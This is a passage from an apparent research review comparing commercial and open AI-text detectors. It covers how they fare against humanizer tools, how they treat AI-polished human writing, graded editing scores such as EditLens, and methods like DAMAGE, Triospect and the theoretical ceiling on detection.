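Genre alone doesn't explain much either. Pangram recognized nearly all the new AI abstracts before humanizing, so scholarly prose wasn't a problem for it. Humanizing could still be more effective on abstracts than on novels or reviews, for example by stripping out academic vocabulary that the detector relies on. Nobody has tested the same versions of a humanizer and detector on both abstracts and these other genres.

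The tests used very different thresholds. On the student essays, moving GPTZero from its default threshold to one with a 5% false-positive rate raised its detection of humanized text from 34.5% to 60.0%. But lowering Pangram's threshold on the abstracts would probably have caught few more humanized texts. Its average score on the humanized abstracts from 2023–2025 was 0.03 to 0.04, and it flagged about 3.4% of the AI versions, as expected if the few flagged texts scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0. A threshold as low as the 0.002 that Jabarian and Imas used for restaurant reviews might have caught some of the unflagged texts, but Karr and colleagues tried only thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, and only on text before humanizing.

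The choice of humanizer may better explain the different results. Pangram's staff trained their classifier only on the output of top-tier tools, because adding the others raised false positives. Jabarian and Imas used a brand from that top tier. Karr and colleagues used one from the lowest tier, which the staff had excluded for its poor writing. If the commercial product follows the published method, Pangram trained it on text from the first brand but perhaps not the second. This explanation fits all four results, but it is a guess, because Pangram doesn't publish its training set.

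The leaderboard results complicate this. The brand that evaded both detectors in Karr and colleagues' test has the lowest leaderboard average, 0.13. At most about a quarter of its scores can therefore have been above 0.5, so most verdicts on its rewrites must have been "AI". The brand from Jabarian and Imas's test, which Pangram caught almost every time, averaged 0.60.

Different versions and settings could produce such a reversal. Karr and colleagues used version 11 of their humanizer, set to "Balanced" strength and doctorate-level writing, but the leaderboard may have used other settings. They collected the vendors' advertising claims between December 2025 and May 2026, so they may also have scored their texts months before the October cycle, which would have given vendors time to improve their detectors. Humanizers change too, and the same brand may use a different rewriting model from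 one month to the next.

The detectors had also changed between the tests. Jabarian and Imas used a Pangram version from May 2025, and Karr and colleagues used version 3.2. In between, Pangram introduced separate classes for lightly and moderately AI-assisted text. It might now put a humanized abstract in one of those classes instead of the fully AI-generated one, and so give it a low AI score. Karr and colleagues report a single score per text, so their results can't confirm this.

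Originality.ai has produced very different results under the same product name. Jabarian and Imas found that at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged only 0.1% of human texts but missed up to 37% of AI texts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tested it on other texts at the same threshold and found a high detection rate but also a tendency to flag human writing.

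Studies with vendor support didn't consistently report better results for that vendor's detector. Pangram's best figures on humanized text come from Jabarian and Imas, who had no vendor funding, rather than from its own staff. Russell and colleagues received free access from both Pangram and GPTZero and found a large difference between the two. Karr and colleagues, who thank Pangram for the use of its detector, report its worst result. A vendor's influence is easier to see in the choice of what to test. Pangram's staff tested only tools from the tier they also trained on, so their study couldn't have revealed a weakness against tools from other tiers.

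The humanizer and its version are the most likely of these explanations. Karr and colleagues tested one tool at one setting, as did Jabarian and Imas, so each study shows only how the detectors did against that tool in that month, not against humanizers in general.

### How far the commercial advantage holds

Among commercial detectors, mainly Pangram holds up better. The two studies that tested Pangram and Binoculars on the same rewritten texts, one of them independent, found Pangram ahead by at least 68 points at the detectors' usual thresholds. Originality.ai probably has an advantage too, but none of these studies compared it with Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT on humanized text.

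GPTZero's advantage is smaller and less consistent. It caught about twice as many humanized student essays as Binoculars at the same false-positive rate. But on RAID's paraphrases in 2024, Binoculars beat GPTZero by 16 points, while GPTZero did better on the synonym swaps. In a later test by Russell and colleagues, GPTZero caught all 30 paraphrased articles and Binoculars caught 18. GPTZero may have improved in the meantime, but the paraphrasing was also different, and 30 articles is a small sample.

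Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT aren't the strongest open detectors, so comparisons with them may overstate the commercial detectors' advantage. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* rates the overall quality of seven detectors on text that hasn't been humanized. Pangram scores highest at 0.982, followed by GPTZero at 0.909. ImBD, an open classifier trained on text that AI models had reworded, ties with Originality.ai at 0.897, ahead of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT.

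Humanizing weakens the better open detectors as well. On Humanize-16K, Bao and colleagues found that ImBD's detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 85% to 34%, and Binoculars' fell from 83% to 30%. RAIDAR, which has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much changes, fell from 77% to 41%. The benchmark included no commercial detectors, so it can't show whether Pangram would have done better on these humanized texts.

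Karr and colleagues tested no open detectors, so their results don't show whether commercial detectors keep any advantage against a humanizer that defeats them. Running Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and ImBD on their 2,568 humanized texts would test this. The open detectors probably wouldn't do much better. Bao and colleagues tested three commercial humanizers, including the brand that defeated the commercial detectors, and Fast-DetectGPT often failed completely against those tools. If the open detectors did fail on these texts too, the commercial detectors would have almost no advantage against that humanizer, because Pangram and GPTZero caught less than 5% of its output.

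## What happens when AI only polishes text a person wrote?

Saha and Feizi (2025) and Perrone and Romano would disagree about whether a detector is wrong to flag an abstract that a researcher wrote and a chatbot polished. Saha and Feizi, in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, would count the flag as a false positive because the model only refined a person's text, whereas Perrone and Romano would count it as a correct detection because a model chose the final wording.

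Karr and colleagues label the same texts both as AI and as human. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the abstracts from 2013–2015 that a model had rewritten. If those abstracts are AI text, Pangram detected 64.4% of them and missed 35.6%. If they are human text that received some help, the 64.4% is a false positive rate. Flagging more of these abstracts would therefore improve Pangram's accuracy under the first label and reduce it under the second.

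On the first reading, a text is the model's if the model chose the words, whoever had the ideas. This suits a school that bans generative AI altogether, or a developer filtering training data. On the second reading, the author is whoever supplied the claims and the analysis, and the model acts as a copy editor. This suits a school that allows help with language but forbids ghostwriting. The second reading is harder to accept when the model has rewritten every sentence than when it has only fixed some commas.

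Results on AI-edited text can be impossible to compare when definitions of it differ. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a benchmark whose lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram defines edited text differently, so the paper gives no score for Pangram 4.1 in that category.

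### Light polishing: APT-Eval

Saha and Feizi built APT-Eval (AI-Polished-Text Evaluation) from 300 human texts, 50 each of blog posts, emails, news articles, game reviews, paper abstracts and speeches. They had five language models polish each text using eleven prompts. Four prompts specified a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven specified the share of words to change, from 1% to 75%. They discarded results that had drifted too far from the original meaning, which left 14,713 polished texts.

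An extremely minor edit can be very small. In one diary entry, GPT-4o added a few commas, capitalized "wednesday" and corrected "better then i expected". The best-known results are for extremely minor edits by Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters:

| Detector | Threshold | Unedited human texts flagged, as reported | Polished texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.03 | 7.5% | 64.7% |
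| GLTR (open) | 0.70 | 6.8% | 52.3% |
| Pangram | 0.01 | 0% | 42.6% |
| ZeroGPT | 0.25 | 3.7% | 32.3% |

The thresholds are those that gave the highest accuracy on 300 human and 300 AI texts. The thresholds for GPTZero and Pangram were extremely low, so a text that GPTZero scored at 4% counted as AI. Some of the flagged texts would probably have passed as human at the 0.50 cutoff that other studies use.

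The reported false-positive rates may also be too low. GPTZero's rate of 7.5% would be 22.5 of the 300 human texts. Eight of the twelve detectors' rates don't correspond to a whole number of texts out of 300, but all twelve rates do out of 600, which suggests that Saha and Feizi divided by the total number of human and AI texts. If so, the true rates are twice as high, and GPTZero flagged 15% of the unedited human texts.

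After extremely minor polishing, detectors flagged an average of 45% of the texts polished by Llama 2, compared with 25% to 32% for the other four models. Llama 2 also strayed most from the originals. The similarity filter removed about a third of its extremely minor edits but only 1% of GPT-4o's, so some of Llama 2's remaining edits may have been heavier than the label implies. DeepSeek-V3, the newest of the five models, had the lowest flag rate across all kinds of polishing, at 23%.

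Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% of texts in which the model was told to change 1% of the words. Its reported false-positive rate on unedited texts was 6%, or 12% if it was calculated with the wrong denominator, so polishing may have made no difference. Binoculars was the most accurate of the twelve detectors on unpolished text, at 88%, with a reported false-positive rate of 1.8%. Saha and Feizi show Binoculars' rates on polished text only in charts, but they write that every detector flagged more minimally polished texts than unedited ones.

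They also conclude that most detectors can't tell light polishing from heavy. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 9.6% of the texts polished at 75%, slightly fewer than at 1%, even though the average edit distance from the original rose from 0.02 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 means identical. The requested degree of polishing is a poor guide to the actual change, though. GPT-4o's texts had an average distance of 0.35 when it was asked only for "minor" polishing and 0.38 when it was asked to change 75% of the words, so a detector would be right to score those two groups alike.

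Polishing had a much larger effect in an Arabic version of the experiment. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) had ten models polish 400 human-written articles. Originality.ai flagged 8% of the unedited articles as AI-written, compared with 88% after Mistral or Gemma 3 was told to change 10% of the words. The researchers kept nearly every polished text, no matter how much its meaning had changed, so some of the edits may have been heavier than 10%.

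### Full rewriting: the ARB benchmark

APT-Eval mostly covers edits that a careful writer might accept without much thought. Perrone and Romano tested heavier AI help in ARB (July 2026), which starts with 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words. For each text, four open models with three to nine billion parameters each wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own text. The rewriting prompts asked them to preserve meaning, facts and approximate length while changing wording and sentence structure where possible. With the originals, this gives 23,400 texts. Perrone and Romano set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human originals.

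| Detector | New AI text | AI text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Two older trained classifiers caught less than 3% of any kind.

Binoculars flagged only 15% of the human text that AI had rewritten. Perrone and Romano treat the other 85% as misses, which makes this a poor result. If rewritten text still counts as human, Binoculars did fairly well, though writers who used AI for a rewrite were still fifteen times as likely to be flagged as those who didn't. Fast-DetectGPT does better than Binoculars if rewritten text counts as AI text and worse if it counts as human.

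The models changed human texts much more than their own. The average edit distance was 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for AI texts, and the human texts also lost more of their length. Perrone and Romano therefore don't claim that human origin by itself explains the gap in detection. To show that, they would need to compare human and AI texts that were changed by similar amounts. This may be hard to do with the same prompt, because language models generally edit human text more than AI text, which is the signal that the detector RAIDAR relies on.

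Text length explains little of the result, because Fast-DetectGPT had about the same amount of text to analyze in both groups. The rewritten human texts average 227 words and the new AI texts 237.

A likelier explanation, which the benchmark doesn't test, is that the person chose the content and the model only reworded it. When a model writes a story from a prompt, it picks both the events and the words, and both tend to be probable. When it rewrites a person's story, it has to keep that person's events, names and odd details, which remain improbable under the scoring model even when the new sentences read smoothly. The federal passages on which Wang and colleagues found below-chance scores were also AI rewrites of human text.

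The difference between 30.8% and 15.1% may come from the scoring models rather than the detectors' formulas, because Perrone and Romano ran Fast-DetectGPT with a pair of Llama 3 models and Binoculars with the older Falcon pair. On rewritten human text, the AUROC was 0.87 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.67 for Binoculars. Fast-DetectGPT therefore ranked most rewrites above most originals, even though most rewrites fell below its strict threshold.

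### Rewritten abstracts and commercial detectors

Karr and colleagues tested commercial detectors. The table shows the share of the unedited abstracts, and of Gemini 3 Flash's rewrites of them, that each detector scored at 0.50 or higher before any humanizing.

| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
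| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article available | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |

Both detectors picked up the rewriting itself. Pangram separated the unedited abstracts from 2013–2015 from their rewrites with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for GPTZero. On the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 85% of the rewrites at a threshold of 0.4 and 80% at 0.6, so changing the threshold made little difference.

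Karr and colleagues describe these rewrites as a proxy for AI assistance that complies with guidelines, but the prompt told the model to rewrite the abstract "to sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. They concede in an appendix that this is closer to light generative rewriting than to grammar correction. Many universities that permit grammar checkers would not permit it, and the 64% to 80% range doesn't estimate how often Pangram flags a student who used AI only to fix spelling.

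The rate rose from 64% to 80% between the two periods partly because Pangram had already flagged 14.9% of the recent abstracts before Gemini polished them. If those stayed flagged and Pangram flagged the rest at the 2013–2015 rate, the total would be about 70%. The remaining ten points or so may come from abstracts whose authors had used AI, but too lightly to be flagged until Gemini added more.

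The rates also differ by discipline. In 2023–2025 they were:

| Discipline | Unedited, Pangram | Unedited, GPTZero | Rewritten, Pangram | Rewritten, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% | 69.9% | 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% | 92.4% | 58.2% |

Karr and colleagues infer that detectors behave unevenly across fields and warn institutions to expect more flags on prose outside science and technology. For the unedited abstracts, the writers' own use of AI better explains the uneven flagging. If the detectors were biased against theology as such, they should have flagged some theology abstracts from 2013–2015, but they flagged none. More authors in theology and political science may have had AI help by 2023–2025, including with translation.

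That explanation fits the gap between the rewritten abstracts less well, because the gap is large for both detectors and the model rewrote every abstract. A model may have more freedom with theology abstracts than with chemistry abstracts, which are full of compound names and measurements it has to leave alone. In Saha and Feizi's data, paper abstracts were the least sensitive to polishing of the six kinds of text. After extremely minor polishing, detectors flagged 16% to 31% of them, depending on the polishing model, compared with 33% to 56% of speeches.

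Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of sanction than evasion with a humanizer. They also warn that flags on edited text and misses on humanized text belong to different readings and can't be treated as the same kind of error. The flag rates alone show only that, under either reading, Pangram flagged most of the rewritten abstracts and under 4% of the AI versions after humanizing. Humanizing the lightly rewritten abstracts also reduced Pangram's flag rate on them to between 3% and 4%. A writer who had used AI only for polish could therefore have avoided nearly all the risk by adding a humanizer, which is a bad incentive for a school to create.

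### Do commercial detectors flag polished text more often?

The figures suggest that commercial detectors flag AI-polished text more often than open ones do, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of Karr and colleagues' rewritten abstracts, while in ARB, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 31% of the rewritten human texts and Binoculars 15%. GPTZero's 38% is much closer to Fast-DetectGPT's rate. The false-positive rates were similar, since zero flags among 306 unedited abstracts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. But a frontier company's model rewrote the abstracts, while small open models rewrote the news, stories and web pages in ARB. The instructions also differed, because Perrone and Romano asked for new wording wherever possible.

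Few comparisons test commercial and open detectors on the same texts. In APT-Eval, the open detector GLTR flagged more of the texts with extremely minor edits by Llama 2 than the commercial detector Pangram did, but fewer than GPTZero, another commercial detector. Open detectors as a group are not more lenient than commercial ones. GLTR also flagged 41% of the texts with extremely minor edits by GPT-4o.

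*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangram's older yes-or-no detector with Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on a mix of human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts. Three of the four researchers work at Pangram. The team set each detector's threshold to separate untouched human text from text with any AI involvement. Pangram's detector classified 80.7% of texts correctly, Fast-DetectGPT 69.1% and Binoculars 68.6%.

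The Binoculars result is almost certainly invalid. Its accuracy and F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) are exactly what a detector would get by flagging every text in that test. The same is true of a second task, separating fully generated text from everything else, where Binoculars scored 31.4%. A low Binoculars score points to AI, so the scale may have been reversed when the thresholds were set. Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy is only half a point better than flagging everything, so it was little use for this purpose either.

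At the same false-positive rate, Pangram probably flags fully rewritten human text more often than Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars do, while GPTZero may flag it only slightly more often. Running Pangram and GPTZero on ARB's 7,200 rewritten human texts, at the same 1% false-positive rate, would show whether they do. The detectors can't be compared fairly on light polishing because Saha and Feizi's thresholds allowed very different numbers of false positives.

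### Scores that grade the amount of editing

A detector that labels text only as human or AI has to put polished text in one of those categories. Thai and colleagues trained EditLens to estimate how much AI changed a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. They had three commercial models edit human texts from before 2022 using 303 different instructions, from fixing mistakes to adding description. They measured each change as one minus the similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited texts. Untouched human text got a target of 0 and fully generated text a target of 1. EditLens learned to predict the number from the edited version alone, because a user such as a teacher wouldn't have the original.

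The target measures how much a text changed, which is useful only if it matches what people mean by heavy editing. Thai and colleagues showed three experienced annotators two AI-edited versions of each of 100 human texts and asked which was edited more. When they treated the target as a fourth annotator and left out ties, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate agreement, so the target is only a reasonable approximation of human judgment.

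EditLens does respond to the amount of AI editing in the tests that Thai and colleagues ran:

- One AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average but changed the score of an AI text by only −0.05.
- When human experts edited AI text, the score fell in 89% of cases.
- On APT-Eval, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the edit distance between the original and polished versions.
- Sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, it was right 90% of the time, against 75% for GPTZero and 73% for Pangram's older detector.

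The last comparison favours EditLens because the test texts came from the same collections and three editing models as its training texts. Its average F1 over the three classes fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails, a genre absent from its training data, and to 0.85 on text from a model not used in training.

Thai and colleagues also applied nine of Grammarly's default commands to 197 human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. A summary of a student's own essay contains only the student's ideas, yet it scores as heavy AI involvement. The score therefore reflects how much AI shaped the wording, and a teacher can't use it to determine how much of the thinking was the student's.

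#### Pangram's and GPTZero's labels

Pangram added the method to its product in December 2025. Pangram (2025) defines light assistance as surface changes such as grammar fixes, updated phrasing and translation, and moderate assistance as added details, restructuring or a changed tone. Texts changed more than that count as fully AI-generated. The company reports labelling 0.14% of human essays as lightly assisted, 0.013% as moderately assisted and 0.0064% as fully AI-generated. It calls drawing the line between the categories "more of an art than a science".

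In an example from Pangram, ChatGPT revised a writer's paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in response to three different requests. The version cleaned up for a literary journal scored 0.52 and was labelled lightly edited. The request to "make the language more vibrant" led to a score of 0.79 and a moderate label. The version rewritten in Ishiguro's style scored 0.89 and was labelled "Fully AI", although a person had written the draft and made its argument.

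These numbers affect how to read Karr and colleagues' results, which came from a later Pangram version with a cutoff of 0.50. They report one score per text but don't say which of Pangram's outputs it was. If it was the assistance score, their study would count a text like the tidied-up Ishiguro paragraph as flagged, though Pangram would label it lightly assisted. At launch, free accounts showed light assistance as "Human" and moderate assistance as "AI-generated", so the same essay could get different verdicts on free and paid accounts.

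GPTZero places AI-polished human text within its AI class. Researchers also make their own choices when they simplify detectors' labels. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* counted text that GPTZero labeled "mixed" as AI. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* counted text that Pangram 4.1 labeled AI-assisted as half AI.

#### Independent tests

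The strongest independent evidence on the graded labels comes from untouched human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain little or no AI text, and Pangram flagged two. An open detector had wrongly flagged 1,593 of the pages, and Pangram labelled no part of those 1,593 as AI or AI-assisted. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* tested Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human documents, and it called none of them AI. Pangram's middle labels therefore seem to be rare on ordinary human text, as the company says.

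There is much less independent evidence on whether the labels grade edited text correctly. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, question whether a single scale runs from human to AI writing. They compared 273,420 AI-edited versions of human texts with untouched human texts and fully generated ones. AI-generated text had a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of word frequencies than human text. Edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than the human originals, and its word frequencies were less even. So on these features, edited text doesn't fall partway between human and AI writing.

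Shan and colleagues also found that neural detectors built to detect editing are much better than simple style features at identifying whether a text was edited, while the style features are much better at distinguishing edited text from generated text. Combining the two improved performance on both tasks. A graded score may therefore be more reliable for detecting that AI was used on a text than for measuring how much it contributed, particularly near the top of the scale.

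A single score can also hide differences in how texts were edited. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, which separates how much of a text a model edited from how strongly it edited those parts, and multiplies the two to get an overall score. A text with half its words edited at a strength of 0.8 scores 0.40 overall, as does one edited throughout at 0.4, though a teacher might view them quite differently. MixDetect's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.94 with EditLens. This shows that another model can reproduce the EditLens score, but it is weak evidence that either score matches a person's judgement. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) tries to distinguish whoever created a text's argument from whoever edited its style, using a separate set of features for each.

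EditLens may also not carry over well to new kinds of writing. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested the open version of EditLens on passages that AI models had written to fill gaps in scientific papers. With a threshold set to flag 0.1% of human passages, the better of two released models caught 25% of the ordinary prose by five frontier models and none of the mathematical proofs. Pangram 4, at its default labels, caught 69% of the prose and 32% of the proofs. AI generated these passages rather than editing human text, so the test covers only the fully AI-written end of the scale, where detection should be easiest.

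All of these edits came from a single command, which is a simplification. Dycke and colleagues recorded 99 people writing more than 350 texts with AI help, including their prompts and the changes made by both the person and the AI. Perrone and Romano report that several synthetic benchmarks differ from these recordings in how much of a text the AI typically writes and how often the writing switches between person and model.

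Translation is the hardest case for the labels. Pangram classifies it as light assistance, but its published scores for a machine-learning conference's peer reviews were less consistent. One reviewer, who had written in Chinese and translated with GPT, reported two moderate results, two heavy and one light. Another, who had used a model only to smooth their English, said all their reviews were labeled fully human. In 2026, Pangram reported that version 3.3 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to flag human text translated with Google Translate.

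## Can detectors be trained to recognise humanized text?

Training on humanized text makes a classifier better at catching it, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how it is measured. The most detailed account is *DAMAGE*, in which Masrour and colleagues compared a baseline version of Pangram's classifier, trained without humanized text, with a final version whose training data included some.

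### How DAMAGE teaches a classifier to ignore humanizing

Masrour and colleagues added humanized versions of both AI and human texts to their detector's training data, keeping each text's original label. If they had humanized only the AI texts, the classifier could have learned to recognise the humanizers' own habits, such as odd synonyms, and would then have flagged anything that had passed through such a tool, even a text that a person wrote. Because those habits occur under both labels, the classifier has to rely on whatever traces of the original author survive. Masrour and colleagues call this learning an invariance, meaning that humanizing a text should not change the verdict.

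The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect web documents of educational quality as a stand-in for student writing, and discard anything that isn't ordinary prose in full sentences.
2. Generate an AI mirror of each document, on the same topic and of the same length.
3. Run both the human documents and their mirrors through humanizers from the top quality tier.
4. Cut the results into chunks of about 300 words and add them to the training data under their original labels.

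The team bought one month's basic subscription to each tool, and the word limits kept humanized text to 0.68% of the dataset. To compensate, they repeated it 18 times as often as other text in training. If 0.68% is the share before this repetition, humanized text made up about 11% of the text used to train the classifier (0.68 × 18 = 12.2 parts, against 99.3 parts of everything else).

The labelling of humanized human essays is debatable because an AI tool reworded them. Perrone and Romano would call them AI text, and Pangram might too under its newer graded labels.

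### Why the gain is 24 points on one measure and 2.5 on another

| Result on student essays | Baseline | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Humanized essays caught, default threshold (0.5) | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| Human essays flagged, default threshold | 0.27% | 3.40% |
| Humanized essays caught, 5% false positives | 95.7% | 98.3% |

At the default threshold of 0.5, the final classifier catches 24 more of every 100 humanized essays than the other classifier, but it also flags about 31 more of every 1,000 human essays. It gives higher scores to both kinds of essay, so the same threshold doesn't make the two classifiers equally strict.

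The 5% comparison sets both detectors to the same false-positive rate. Lowering the baseline's threshold to reach that rate raises its detection rate from 73.1% to 95.7% without retraining. Most of the humanized essays it had missed were therefore already scoring higher than 95% of human essays, but below the default threshold of 0.5. For example, if 95% of human essays score below 0.05, the default threshold misses a humanized essay that scores 0.30, even though it scores higher than nearly all human essays. The extra training mainly pushed such essays past 0.5, and improved detection at the 5% false-positive rate by only 2.5 points.

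After rewriting, detector scores often land in the middle of the scale. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of many kinds of detector, tested them on ChatGPT answers humanized by a small language model. After heavy humanizing, detection at a threshold of 0.5 fell much more than AUROC did, because scores moved towards 0.5 but not all the way into the human range. On one of the benchmark's two collections, no detector's AUROC fell below 0.857.

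A customer who leaves the settings alone gets the default figures, with both the large gain and the extra false accusations. The 5% figures show how well the scores separate the two groups, but they assume that the user knows where to put the threshold. *Humanized but Still True?* calls a threshold set on the evaluation texts an oracle operating point, useful for ranking detectors but not for predicting their performance in use. A university would probably want the comparison at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower, and the results don't settle which classifier is better there. At 0.27% false positives the baseline catches 73.1%, and the final classifier might catch more or fewer at the same rate.

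The gains on RAID were also small. At a 5% false positive rate, the final classifier caught 93.0% of paraphrased texts, up from the baseline's 91.6%, and 97.0% of texts with synonym swaps, up from 96.2%. Some of the improvement may come from RAID's own training texts, a few of which the team added in the last training run. When the team tuned a humanizer against the final classifier, the classifier still caught 93.2% of the humanizer's output at the default threshold.

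### What the ablations add

Masrour and colleagues also trained three variants of the final classifier, each with one ingredient changed, to find out which ingredients mattered.

| Training data | Humanized essays caught, 5% false positives | Caught, default threshold | Human essays flagged, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.5% |
| Humanizers from all three quality tiers | 98.9% | 98.9% | 6.0% |
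| No humanized human texts | 96.8% | 95.6% | 3.2% |
| Whole documents instead of chunks | 96.7% | 95.6% | 3.1% |

Adding the poorer humanizers to the training data raised detection by 1.5 points at the default threshold but nearly doubled the false positives. At 5% false positives, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points, which is within the margins of error. One possible reason is that garbled rewrites keep so little of the source that the classifier is trained on very similar texts with opposite labels, which makes its predictions less confident on ordinary essays too. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

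The team kept the false-positive rate down by leaving these tools out of training, but this may make the detector miss more of their output. Pangram wrote in August 2025 that its detector is more likely to catch a humanizer's output when that output is more readable. That would fit the detector's failure on Karr and colleagues' abstracts, which went through a bottom-tier tool. A vendor that trains on bad humanizers catches more of their output but flags more human writers.

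The variant trained without humanized human texts is the closest test of the invariance idea. It caught 1.4 points fewer humanized essays, about twice the margin of error, and flagged slightly fewer human ones. So training on those texts probably improved detection a little, but it didn't protect ordinary human essays. It should matter most for people who put their own writing through a humanizer, and the test set contains no such essays. Shill and Nandi criticize robustness tests in general because evaluators usually alter only the machine text, although people routinely run their own writing through grammar tools. An apparent gain can turn into a loss once the human texts are altered too.

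### Scoring content and wording separately

Triospect, the method that Bao and colleagues built alongside Humanize-16K, scores a text's wording and content separately, on the assumption that a humanizer changes the wording much more than the content. It does not need a large training set with examples from each humanizer.

1. **Separate.** A small open language model, Qwen3-4B, writes two variants of the text. One simplifies the text and keeps its meaning. The other keeps the manner of writing and swaps the subject for a generic one. In the paper's example, a short story about Jane returning a lost puppy becomes a single plain sentence in the content variant. In the expression variant it becomes a story of the same shape about Alex and a kitten.
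2. **Measure.** An existing detector, such as Fast-DetectGPT, scores the original and both variants, which gives three numbers per text.
3. **Classify.** Bao and colleagues fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in three dimensions to the scores of known human texts, and another to those of known AI texts. The closer a new text's three numbers are to the AI group, the higher its probability of being AI.

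The last step uses Bayes' rule:

probability of AI = AI density ÷ (λ × human density + AI density)

λ is the number of human texts expected for each AI text. If a text's scores are three times as common among AI texts as among human ones, the probability that it is AI-written is 3 ÷ (1 + 3) = 75% when λ is 1, and 3 ÷ (9 + 3) = 25% when λ is 9.

The content variant helps because Qwen rewords every text, human or AI, in the same plain style. This removes much of the humanizer's wording, so any remaining difference in predictability must come largely from the ideas. On the mixture of unaltered and humanized texts, adding the content score alone raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.770 to 0.898, and the expression score added only 0.003 more.

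In the main experiment, Bao and colleagues combined the method with three detectors, and it improved each of them on the humanized texts alone:

| Detector | AUROC alone | AUROC with Triospect | Detection at 1% false positives, alone | With Triospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.627 | 0.850 | 31% | 44% |
| Binoculars | 0.629 | 0.848 | 30% | 35% |
| ImBD | 0.821 | 0.879 | 34% | 41% |

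Simpler measures such as log-perplexity also improved. Two trained classifiers, RADAR and a RoBERTa model, were ineffective at scoring the rewritten variants, probably because they were not trained on that style of text.

The "22.3%" improvement in the paper's abstract is a rise of 22.3 points in Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC. At a strict threshold, the detection rate rises by 13 points, and the best combination still catches only 44% of the humanized texts. RAIDAR without Triospect has a higher AUROC on these texts (0.911) and catches 41%. On the full mixture, though, it catches 19%, against 63% for Fast-DetectGPT with Triospect, and it takes about 20 seconds per text instead of two.

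On RAID's altered texts, Triospect raised Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 39% to 61% at a 1% false positive rate. It did not significantly improve detection of texts with synonym swaps, one of the changes that hurt likelihood-based detectors most.

Bao and colleagues call their method training-free, though its classifying step needs labelled examples. Twenty pairs of texts worked as well as the full development set of thousands. The results also hardly changed when the team left a source model, a genre or a language out of the development set. But the development texts came from the same six humanizing methods as the test texts, so a new humanizer would be a harder test.

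*IdeaLens* (October 2026) removes almost all of a document's wording before classifying it. A language model reduces each document to an outline, which lists steps such as "event account" or "evaluation" with a short description of each. The classifier learns from a million such outlines, labelled human or AI by Pangram. On ten benchmarks of human writing that AI had polished or reworded, it flagged an average of 5.6% of documents as AI, compared with 52.0% for Pangram 4. This suggests that rewording should also do little to hide AI ideas from it. However, it flagged 68% of 50 stories that people had written from scratch using an AI-generated outline, while Pangram flagged 8%. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on whether the reader wants to know who chose the words or who had the ideas.

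### Is there a ceiling on detection?

A detector can fail because its builders missed a difference between human and AI text, or because rewriting has removed every difference. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit that applies to every possible detector and depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

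The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its detection rate minus its false-positive rate, which is Youden's J, can therefore never exceed TV. With a TV of 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts. Averaging this maximum over all false-positive rates gives the ceiling on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

- For TV = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595.
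- For TV = 0.3, it is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755.

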